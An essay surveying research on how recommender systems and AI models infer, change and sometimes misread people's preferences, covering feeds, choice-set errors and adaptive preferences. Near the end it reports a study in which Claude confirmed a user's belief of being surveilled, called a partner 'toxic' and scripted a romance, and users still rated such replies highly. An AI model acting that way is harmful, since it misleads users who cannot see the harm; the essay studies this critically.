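Teachers, novelists and friends change what people want, and people often seek them out for that reason. A student may take a course on modern art because she finds it baffling and hopes to come to like it. If a feed could have the same effect, keeping her tastes fixed would do her a disservice. AI can also change people's minds in ways most of us would welcome. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months.

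The student wants to like modern art, which is a preference about her own preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish this from a preference about how one's preferences change. She might be glad to learn the taste from a good teacher but object to getting it from a feed that exploited her boredom. Franklin and colleagues discuss the view that manipulation is wrong because it keeps people from understanding why they want what they want. By that standard, even a small hidden push is unacceptable, while deliberate learning is acceptable even if it changes someone a great deal.

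Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that feeds often frustrate such second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about those desires. A man who wishes he cared less about celebrity gossip may still click on it every night. But Brown thinks recommendations can also help people understand themselves, by prompting them to ask whether they are, or want to be, the person the feed seems to be addressing. This works better if the service explains its recommendations, since otherwise people may draw the wrong conclusions about themselves.

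Franklin and colleagues point out that a person's second-order desires shouldn't always take priority. Someone may love pop music and feel vaguely that he ought to prefer Bach. It would be strange for an assistant to give this weak wish more weight than his love of pop.

### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will change people's preferences, and proposes limits on how much. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with their expected preferences under a baseline:

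divergence at time t = distance between (expected preferences with the system) and (expected preferences with the baseline)

The divergences over the whole period must add up to no more than an influence budget B, and the divergence at any one time must stay below a cap.

Suppose a woman's taste for short videos would stay at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 under the baseline. With the system, it rises to 45, 50 and 55 over three months. The divergences of 5, 10 and 15 use up 30 points of the budget. If monthly divergence is capped at 12, the system exceeds the cap in the third month.

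As written, the formula has two weaknesses. First, it compares averages, so if a feed had an equal chance of pushing someone ten points to the political left or ten points to the right, the expected shift would be zero. Second, the cap limits only the distance from the baseline, although *Constructive Alignment* presents it as a limit on the speed of change. The cap would allow a jump of eleven points overnight but not a drift of thirteen points over ten years. Both problems look fixable, for example by comparing the whole range of outcomes and by capping the change from month to month.

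The choice of baseline is a harder problem. Suppose the woman's taste for short videos would be 40 after three months with a random feed, 52 with last year's version of the app, and 25 if a film teacher had picked her videos. With the current app it is 55, so the divergence from these baselines is 15, 3 and 30. With a cap of 12, the app passes only if the company compares it with last year's version. A company that updated its baseline every year could shift her taste by three points a year and pass every time, even though the total shift after ten years would be 30 points.

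*Constructive Alignment* leaves the choice of baseline open. It suggests that minimal intervention might be the right comparison in some settings and a human tutor in others. It also notes that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

The company has an interest in choosing a lenient baseline. A regulator would be more independent, but would have to decide for millions of people what counts as a normal change in taste. Letting users choose seems fairer, since some want the system to teach them and others want to be left alone, but their choice may depend on when the company asks. Bob, for example, might choose a different baseline after his conversion than before it.

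*Constructive Alignment* also proposes that people should endorse the outcome when they look back on it. This wouldn't protect Bob, because he ends up pleased. Its rule that a system shouldn't increase people's factual errors might protect him from conspiracy theories, but it doesn't apply to a taste for short videos.

### What field experiments have found

Experiments on real platforms can provide a baseline by giving some users a different feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it boosted videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. Among users who received the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

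Luo and colleagues think that some users had wanted more celebrity videos all along. The platform had rarely shown them any, so it had little evidence of this demand until the campaign. As support, they cite changes in what the feed showed afterwards and differences between users who had previously seen more or less of this content. They may well be right, but the campaign might also have given people a taste for celebrity videos, and those who had seen few of them before would have had the most room to develop one. Random assignment shows that the campaign caused the increase, but not whether the demand already existed.

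Researchers have found clearer evidence of a shift in political opinions. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, according to passages from the paper quoted in a post about the study. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The switch had no significant effect on which party they identified with.

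Switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the shift. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following those accounts afterwards. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so the algorithm still influenced what these users saw. Anyone who used that feed as a baseline for existing users would underestimate how much the algorithm had changed them.

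This may help explain why an earlier study found no effect. Turning off Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 US election did not measurably change participants' political attitudes, according to Bocconi University. But they had used Facebook with the algorithm on before the study, so it couldn't show whether the algorithm had already influenced them.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a video site modelled on YouTube. Large changes to the recommendations altered what people watched but had little effect on their views about policy. This is good evidence that a single session of filter-bubble recommendations does not transform people's views. It is weaker evidence about years of daily use, because participants watched for only 23 minutes on average,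 according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Political opinions may also be harder to change than a taste for jazz or celebrity videos, which none of these experiments measured.

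## What does a system learn from choices made under barriers?

What a recommender shows people limits what they can choose, but so do rents, staircases and bus timetables. The recommender doesn't control these and usually has no record of them. A wheelchair user who orders takeaway every Friday because every nearby restaurant has steps at the door leaves the same record as a neighbour who orders it because they like eating at home.

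*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a system is wrong about which options a person had. In its opening example, a robot watches a shopper buy peanuts. The shop sells an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. The robot assumes she considered both, so it infers that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

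The shopper could find the cheap pack next week, whereas a structural barrier may last for years. But the system makes the same mistake in both cases, and we can calculate the damage.

### Ten Fridays

Suppose the wheelchair user would most like to eat in a restaurant (option A, utility 2). She likes takeaway less (B, utility 1) and cooking least (C, utility 0). She can't get into a restaurant, so her choice set is {B, C}, and on Friday she orders takeaway.

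A food app compares two hypotheses about her. The first is correct. The second is also correct about takeaway and cooking but gives restaurants a utility of 0, so she likes them no more than cooking. The app starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 50% and uses the standard choice formula with b = 1.

If the app knows her real choice set, the probability that she orders takeaway is

P(B) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.731

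under both hypotheses, because the utility of restaurants doesn't appear in the formula. Her order therefore says nothing about restaurants, and the app's belief stays at 50%.

If the app assumes that she could have chosen any of the three, the probabilities differ:

- If she loves restaurants, P(B) = e¹ / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.245
- If she doesn't, P(B) = e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.576

By Bayes' rule, the probability the app assigns to the truth falls to 0.245 / (0.245 + 0.576), or 30%, after one takeaway. It falls to 15% after two, 1.4% after five and about 0.02% after ten.

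If she cooks on some of those Fridays, the result is the same. Like a takeaway, cooking is 2.4 times as likely under the false hypothesis, so it lowers the probability the app assigns to the true one by exactly as much. In effect, the app counts the evenings when she didn't go to a restaurant.

In the earlier examples of session lengths and documentaries, more data of the same kind failed to settle a question, but here they lead the app to treat a false conclusion as almost certain.

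The app could do much better by allowing for the possibility of a barrier. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that restaurants are permanently out of her reach, whatever her tastes. Its estimated probability that she loves them falls to about 20% after three Fridays, but recovers to 35% after ten and almost 50% after thirty. By then, the app's model implies that she probably can't go to restaurants but leaves open whether she would like to, which is the right conclusion from her record.

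This calculation assumes that barriers are unrelated to tastes. If people who love restaurants tend to move to areas where restaurants are accessible to them, then living in an area where they are inaccessible would be some evidence that a person doesn't love restaurants.

### Five ways to be wrong about someone's options

Freedman and colleagues sort these mistakes into five classes. The classes depend on whether the system leaves out options the person had, adds options she didn't have, or does both. They also depend on whether she could take the best option among all those she had and those the system included.

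A simulation tested each class 24 times. A simulated person demonstrates a route across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot infers how much she minds lava and long journeys. The robot then plans its own route. Regret is how much worse that route is, by the person's real preferences, than the one the robot would have planned if it had known her options.

| Class | Could she take the best option? | The robot's mistake about her options | Average regret |
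|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds some | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds some | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the robot's mistake often didn't change its route enough to matter. Swapping the person's actual options with the ones the robot assumes turns a class A1 case into a class A2 case, and the robot gains in the second whatever it lost in the first. Freedman and colleagues prove that these mistakes cancel out on average, giving an expected regret of zero, if both versions are equally likely and the person would make the same choice in each.

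That result doesn't help people whose barrier keeps them from the option they like best, because they are in B2 or B3. The peanut shopper and the wheelchair user are both in B2.

Class B3 is the most dangerous, with a regret of 24.7 in the worst test. In Freedman and colleagues' illustration, the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the slightly better one. The robot doesn't know about the other route and wrongly assumes that she could have taken several shorter ones with less lava. Her route is the longest and has the most lava of those the robot considers, so the robot infers that she likes long journeys and lava, when she actually dislikes both.

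Something similar could happen with a careers app. Suppose a woman without a car wants a short commute and good pay. Only two employers on a bus route will hire her: a warehouse ninety minutes away and a farm two hours away that pays even less. She takes the warehouse job. The app doesn't list the farm job, but it lists a dozen better-paid jobs in town and treats them all as open to her. Because the warehouse job has the longest commute and lowest pay of those listed, the app infers that she likes long commutes and low pay, and looks for more jobs like that.

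If the farm had been in the app's data, the app would have had at least one piece of evidence that she prefers better pay and a shorter commute. This is why B2 is usually milder than B3. The exception is someone with only one real option, like the peanut shopper, whose choice can be the worst on the system's list even if the system has left nothing out.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming too many options, since this makes B3 less likely. For people facing barriers, though, it mostly replaces a B3 mistake with a B2 mistake, the kind the food app made. A B2 mistake may also be harder to notice, because nothing a person does will contradict the assumption that they have more options than they do. If a system assumes too few options, someone will eventually choose one it had ruled out.

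The regret figures come from small grids and randomly selected sets of routes, so they can't show how often real systems make each mistake. But the same mistakes can occur with barriers other than lava.

### Learning without knowing the options

Economists often have to analyse choices without knowing which options people had. One cautious approach is to assume only that everyone had at least a certain number of options. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) works out what choices can reveal under this assumption. Suppose there are ten options and a person always takes the best one available to her. If she could choose from at least eight, her choice must be among her top three. If she could choose from at least two, her choice rules out only her least favourite. In the takeaway example, an observer who assumed that she took the best of at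 least two of the three options could conclude only that takeaway isn't the one she likes least.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to car insurance, where households choose a deductible, the amount they pay after an accident before the insurer pays anything. In earlier studies of insurance and other risky choices, researchers had inferred a fear of risk so strong that many economists found it implausible. Barseghyan and colleagues found that if households followed the standard theory of choice under risk, more than three in four must have had limited choice sets to account for their choices. With limited choice sets, the data fit people who don't mind risk very much, and at least a quarter of the households would be practically indifferent to it.

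A household that pays extra for a low deductible may be anxious, or it may not have $1,000 in the bank to cover a high one. Someone who ignored the second possibility would mistake a lack of savings for a fear of risk. The insurance data can't show how often a lack of savings explained the choice, since some households may have been quoted only a few of the deductibles.

The assumption can also change which products seem popular. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates what share of a market each brand would have if everyone considered every brand. In one market, when the paper treated the set of brands each person considered as known, brand K came first with 29% and brand O had 17%. When it treated those sets as unknown, O rose to 50% and K fell to 10%.

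Trying every possible choice set quickly becomes impractical, because even twenty options can form more than a million sets. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) develops a simpler approach, which builds the choice set from the person's past choices. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, use the term "sufficient set" for a combination of observed choices that lies within the person's true choice set. For the wheelchair user, this set would contain takeaway and cooking. Leaving restaurants out would keep the app from wrongly inferring that she dislikes them, but also from learning that she loves them.

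To learn that, it needs choices that include restaurants. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) explains when choices from different sets can be combined. Suppose some commuters choose between cycling and the bus, and others choose between the train and driving. Their journeys will not show whether commuters prefer cycling to the train, however many are recorded. But if a third group can choose between cycling and the train, that comparison links all four options.

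This works if the groups have similar tastes, so the options people consider mustn't depend on what they like. The food app could look at wheelchair users in a town with step-free restaurants. If many of them eat out on Fridays, that would be some evidence that this woman would too.

### When low spending looked like low need

The best-documented case of a system misreading the effects of a barrier comes from American healthcare. It concerns what people need rather than what they prefer, but the mistake is much the same. Hospitals use software to find patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program that measured each patient's need by the predicted cost of their care.

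The study used records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. If the software had treated equally ill patients equally, the Black share of those who qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

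The software did its task reasonably well, in that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest other barriers, including transport, inflexible jobs, childcare, discrimination and a well-founded distrust of doctors.

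In the spending records, Black patients had lower costs for specialists and planned surgery than other patients who were equally ill, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. That looks more like getting care late than needing less of it, but adding all the costs into one total hid the pattern.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same kind of data. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. Changing what the software predicted made a large difference without any new information about the patients. Doctors, who had the final say on who joined the programme, corrected much less of the problem. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

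The study covered one program at one hospital but has been widely influential. The researchers later produced a corrected algorithm, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses the case as its example of "label bias" and tells evaluators to check whether what a model predicts is a good stand-in for what patients need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case to examine which facts about patients such a model should use.

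That choice matters because extra information can make this kind of mistake worse. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives five minutes from a clinic and spends $8,000 a year on care, while the other lives two hours away and spends $5,000. A model without data on where they live might predict $6,500 for both and correctly rank them as equally in need. Adding their distance from the clinic improves the model's cost predictions but makes it rank the second patient as less in need of help.

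Clicks can mislead a recommender in the same way. Obermeyer and colleagues mention earlier research that found women were less likely to see job advertisements for highly paid positions. A woman who never sees such an advertisement can't click on it, and a system that treats clicks as a measure of interest would score her as less interested in those jobs.

### When access explained very little

Research on food deserts, areas where healthy food is expensive or hard to buy, suggests that a barrier does not always explain the behaviour around it, although it did in the hospital study.

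Rich Americans buy much healthier groceries than poor ones, and shops in poor neighbourhoods stock less healthy food. Many public health researchers and politicians concluded that poor people ate badly because they couldn't get healthier food, and the US government has spent hundreds of millions of dollars helping shops open in these areas. *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality* (Allcott, Diamond and colleagues, 2019) tested this explanation with grocery records from a panel of about 61,000 households a year and the opening dates of 6,721 supermarkets.

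When a supermarket opened nearby, people's purchases became only slightly healthier. Differences in access to supermarkets explained at most 1.5% of the gap in healthy eating between the richest and poorest quarters of households. People mostly switched to the new shop from other supermarkets. Even households in areas without a supermarket already bought 85% of their groceries at supermarkets, because they were willing to travel. Households that moved to areas where people ate better didn't change much, at least in the first few years.

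Allcott and colleagues also modelled what people would buy if poor households had the same products and prices as rich ones. Equal access closed only about 10% of the gap between them, and the researchers attribute the other 90% to differences in demand. A system that saw a poor family buying crisps and assumed the family really preferred vegetables would therefore often be wrong about what they would buy if a supermarket opened next door.

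"Demand" here is whatever remains after accounting for prices and availability, so it can include habits, knowledge, free time and a decent kitchen as well as taste. Education was associated with about 20% of the difference in demand between richer and poorer households, and knowledge of nutrition with another 14%. The model also estimates that the poorest quarter would pay an extra $0.43 per 1,000 calories for the healthiest diet rather than the least healthy one, while the richest quarter would pay an extra $1.14. Some of that difference may reflect how much a dollar matters to each household rather than how much it values healthy food.

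A subsidy might work where new shops didn't. In the model, making healthy food cheaper for the poorest quarter could close the whole gap for about $11 billion a year, or 15% of the food stamp budget. So price can change what these families buy, even though differences in the prices they now face explain little of the gap.

One of the two studies found that a barrier lowered people's use of care well below their need for it, while the other found that a barrier that looked just as important had little effect on diets. A system that knew only that a barrier existed couldn't tell whether it had much effect on people's behaviour. Allcott and colleagues could estimate the effect on diets because shops opened, people moved and prices varied between cities.

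### The cost of telling the system

An assistant has an advantage over a grocery record because its users can explain their choices. The wheelchair user could correct the choice set in one sentence by saying that she can't manage steps, and the assistant could then look for step-free restaurants. But some people have to explain much more than others.

In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that the burdens fall most heavily on people in marginalised groups. The first burden is extra work. AI models tend to default to the outlook of Western, educated and relatively rich people, so users who fit that description rarely have to correct them. Other users have to notice the wrong assumption, explain it and hope the explanation works, sometimes repeatedly.

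Users whose lives don't match the defaults may also have to give up some privacy. A man whose life does match them can get good advice on planning a holiday without revealing anything sensitive. Another man may first have to mention that he uses a wheelchair, that he is gay and would rather avoid countries where that is illegal, or that his immigration status makes it risky to travel. Even if he doesn't say so, the system may infer it from the suggestions he rejects.

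Giving the assistant personal information can also backfire. Cha describes research in which GPT was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to users whose names suggested that they were Black, and *Little Women* to users with women's names. She calls the resulting choice a "personalization double bind." People who refuse personalisation get answers designed for the majority, while those who accept it may get answers based on a stereotype of their group.

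*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that people with minority preferences gain the most from personalisation because a model trained on everyone's preferences serves them badly. It also argues that nobody else loses, and that a personalised assistant saves people from explaining themselves repeatedly.

Both are position papers, and neither measures the effort or loss of privacy involved. The papers are also partly about different problems. Without memory, someone who needs step-free routes may have to mention it in every conversation about travel. With memory, she might say it once, but the company then has a lasting record of her disability. Claude's default of leaving health out of its memory protects people's privacy, but those with a medical reason for their choices have to change the setting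 or keep repeating that reason.

Asking people to configure a system themselves has a similar drawback. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, points out that this disadvantages people who lack the time, technical skill or confidence to do it well. These may be the people whose circumstances differ most from what the designers expected.

Even a system that knows about every barrier may have little to offer. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) studies software that tells people how to reverse an automated decision, for example by raising their income by 10% to get a bank loan. Such advice is useless to someone who can't get a raise. In the paper's simulations, loan applicants could change at least one of income, savings, loan duration and loan amount. When they could change all four,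 a method that searched for realistic plans found one that would reverse the decision for 96% of applicants. That figure fell to 80% with three, 54% with two and 22% with only one.

A faster method seemed to do much better, finding a successful plan for 84% of the applicants who could change only one thing. But only 26% of its recommendations for this group led to financial profiles at least as plausible as the applicants' original ones. Budde and colleagues generated the constraints randomly rather than asking real applicants about theirs, so the exact figures don't describe any actual bank. But they show that software that ignores people's constraints can look far more helpful than it is.

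### When the wish itself has changed

After ten years of takeaways, the wheelchair user may stop wanting to eat in restaurants. Her preference would then be adaptive, meaning that it formed or weakened because better options were out of reach.

The usual illustration of how people stop wanting what they can't have is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used it in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to challenge the idea that a good society is one that satisfies people's preferences. If people adapt like the fox, a society could satisfy more preferences by offering less. Elster distinguished this change in preferences, which people don't notice, from deciding to want something more attainable. A runner who injures her knee and sets out to learn to love swimming has also adapted, but she knows what she is doing and why.

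Amartya Sen wrote about people who had been deprived for so long that they no longer complained about it. One of his examples was a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but fewer than 3% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Anyone who used these answers to decide who needed medical care would have given priority to the widowers.

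Martha Nussbaum described a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They hadn't thought of these conditions as unhealthy or as something to protest about until a government programme began to discuss the conditions with them.

The ten Fridays example shows why adaptive preferences are a different problem from hidden ones. Suppose the woman's utility for restaurants really has fallen from 2 to 0. The app that wrongly treats restaurants as available to her now assigns a 99.98% probability to her not caring for them. This conclusion is right only by luck, because the app would have reached it even if she still wanted to go. An app using her real choice set would still give 50%. Correcting the choice set can prevent a false conclusion, but it can't recover a wish she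 no longer has.

Removing the barrier would help distinguish the two cases. If a step-free restaurant opened on her street, she would go on about 67% of Fridays if she still loved eating out, and about 21% if her taste had adapted. Yet those few visits might revive the old taste, so her choices in the first months wouldn't show what she would want in the long run. If she stayed at home, an observer still couldn't tell whether she had lost the taste or never had it.

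The same doubt applies to the food deserts. When a supermarket opened and families kept buying the same food, this showed that access wasn't holding them back at that moment, but not where their tastes came from. *Intergenerational Diet*, a study of how Swiss parents pass on their eating habits, describes a general consensus that diets are highly persistent, even after major personal shocks. Allcott and colleagues mention research by Stefan Hut which found that moving had little effect on people's diets at first, but that in the long run their diets were more closely associated with local habits. So some of the 90% that Allcott and colleagues attribute to demand may result from what was available to people, or to their parents, many years ago.

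### Who gets to call a preference adaptive?

If a preference results from deprivation, it seems wrong to treat it as conclusive evidence of what the person wants. But someone has to decide which preferences these are. Critics have long argued that this invites paternalism, in which well-off outsiders find a poor woman's choices hard to understand and conclude that she doesn't know what she wants.

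Uma Narayan made this objection in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), drawing on the lives of secluded, veiled women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi. Many of them disliked parts of the arrangement, but they also gained status and security from it and knew the consequences of defying it. Narayan described them as bargaining with their circumstances rather than absorbing their community's values without thinking.

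Elizabeth Barnes raised a related problem in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). Many disabled people say that they are happy with their lives and wouldn't choose to be non-disabled. Barnes argued that explaining this as sour grapes assumes what it is supposed to prove, that being disabled is worse. The same reasoning could be used to dismiss almost anyone who is content to belong to a group that others look down on.

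We can't solve the problem by discounting every preference that adjusted to circumstances. Nussbaum pointed out that children who want to fly like birds get over it, and are probably better off for doing so. She proposed judging preferences against a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, such as living in good health and moving about safely. On this view, the Andhra Pradesh women's acceptance of dirty water is a problem because clean water is essential to health, while the child's acceptance of being unable to fly isn't. This standard is clear, but it makes the charge of paternalism more pressing because the women didn't write the list.

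Serene Khader tried to answer the charge in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and would probably change if she had better conditions and a chance to think about it. She doesn't take such a preference to mean that the person can't think for herself. A woman who always feeds her husband and sons first, and goes hungry as a result, may still run a business shrewdly and have firm opinions about her daughter's schooling.

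Khader also lists three mistakes that outsiders tend to make. The first is to treat a structural constraint as a psychological one. The woman may eat last because her husband would throw her out if she didn't, in which case there is nothing wrong with her preferences. The food app makes the same mistake. The second is to overlook a trade-off, such as when she gives up food to keep her in-laws' support. The third is to confuse an unfamiliar way of life with a bad one.

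Because these mistakes are easy to make, Khader treats the suspicion that a preference is adaptive as a reason to talk with the person, not as permission to overrule them. An aid worker who suspects it should find out what the woman's options are and what she thinks of them, and the two should decide together what, if anything, to change. Khader expects most people to seek a basically good life when they have a real chance of one, so the remedy is usually to offer better options rather than to correct people's wishes.

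This answers much of the objection about disrespect. Some outside judgement remains, because someone needs an idea of what flourishing is before they can become suspicious. Khader keeps that idea minimal and wants people from many cultures to help define it. That seems reasonable for hunger or violence, on which there is wide agreement, but less helpful in the case of a woman who never applies for management jobs.

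A mother who doesn't apply for a promotion may want it but know that her employer doesn't promote mothers. She may have decided that the extra money isn't worth the evenings away from her children. She may have stopped wanting it after years of watching others get promoted, or she may simply prefer the work she does now. Khader's approach would require someone to talk to her and learn how her workplace treats women. A careers app that had only her job applications would have the same record in all four cases.

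## Does satisfying inferred preferences make users better off?

A careers app could predict a woman's preferences perfectly, and show her exactly the jobs she would choose, without making her life any better. Nobody can measure welfare directly, so researchers compare people's behaviour with other evidence, such as what they say they want to see, how satisfied they are with their lives, and whether they regret what they did.

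### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each user: the top ten picked by Twitter's algorithm and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said how its author seemed to feel, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

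The table shows how the tweets the algorithm selected differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how much individual tweets vary).

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
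| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

The last two differences are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random recent tweet about 52% of the time. Among political tweets, it would be rated lower about 55% of the time.

Twitter's own experiments had already found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So judged by their behaviour, people preferred the algorithm, but when asked, they preferred it only slightly, and on politics they preferred to do without it.

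Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

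So a feed that people say they want could be more pleasant, but they could learn less from it about what their opponents think. It is hard to say whether that would make them better off.

The audit has other limits. It captured one moment in 2023, the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and people don't normally grade twenty tweets in a row. The algorithm had also influenced which accounts people followed, so the newest tweets weren't a neutral baseline.

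*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. Participants mostly explained this gap by blaming the algorithm for putting engagement first. The study excluded people whose choices matched what they said they wanted, so it can't show how common the gap is.

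### Changing what people see

Experiments can test whether a more engaging feed improves people's lives. In the experiment on X that found a shift in political opinions, Gauthier and colleagues also measured engagement and life satisfaction. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. After seven weeks, switching in either direction had made no significant difference to life satisfaction.

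The extra engagement may have done people no good, or a question about life as a whole may be too broad to detect the effect of a slightly better or worse feed. Either way, the company would have seen an improvement in its engagement figures that didn't appear in people's own assessments of their lives.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feeds designed for something better than engagement would leave users happier. It tried five designs on 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election, using a browser extension to change what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. One design promoted compassionate and curious posts and demoted insults and outrage, another added reliable news, and a third replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.

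On average, the new feeds made people slightly less hostile to the other party. The gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. But the feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this came from the news and stereotype versions.

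*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post by the project's team, suggests two reasons. The team hadn't tested its designs on users first, and reading more about the other side may be "kind of a downer".

Engagement barely changed. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so a full redesign might have larger effects, good or bad.

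These feeds may have been better for society but slightly worse for the people reading them, which is a reason not to treat "better than engagement" as a single goal. A feed could also make its users better off in ways they don't enjoy, but there was no sign of that in users' well-being in this experiment.

### When users approve of bad advice

Bad advice from an assistant can do more harm than a poor feed that wastes an evening, for example by ending a marriage. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic.

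They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation might lead someone to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. In some conversations, for example, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives and intelligence agencies were watching them. In others it declared someone's partner "toxic", or wrote every message in a romance, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before replying.

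Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average.

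Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, but they were still above average when users had come to believe something false.

The low ratings are less informative than they seem, because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who say they regret a conversation will rate it badly. But the high ratings from misled users show that ratings can't detect harms users don't know about. If an assistant helps convince a woman that her colleagues are spying on her, she will probably be grateful. If the company surveyed her afterwards, she would say the conversation had been extremely useful.

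Sharma and colleagues are cautious about what the ratings show. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who leave ratings may not be typical, the classifiers make mistakes, and the researchers couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. A conversation with the potential for harm also may not cause any. A man who lets an assistant write a difficult email to his brother may still be glad of it ten years later. The researchers note that the higher ratings may partly reflect a genuine wish to let someone else decide.

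Developers usually train assistants on more than raw thumbs data. They often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which responses people prefer, and then reward the assistant for responses that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies to each conversation didn't much change how common disempowering replies were. So the preference model didn't show the bias found in the ratings, but it didn't correct the assistant's behaviour either.

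### How thumbs data contributed to a flattering ChatGPT

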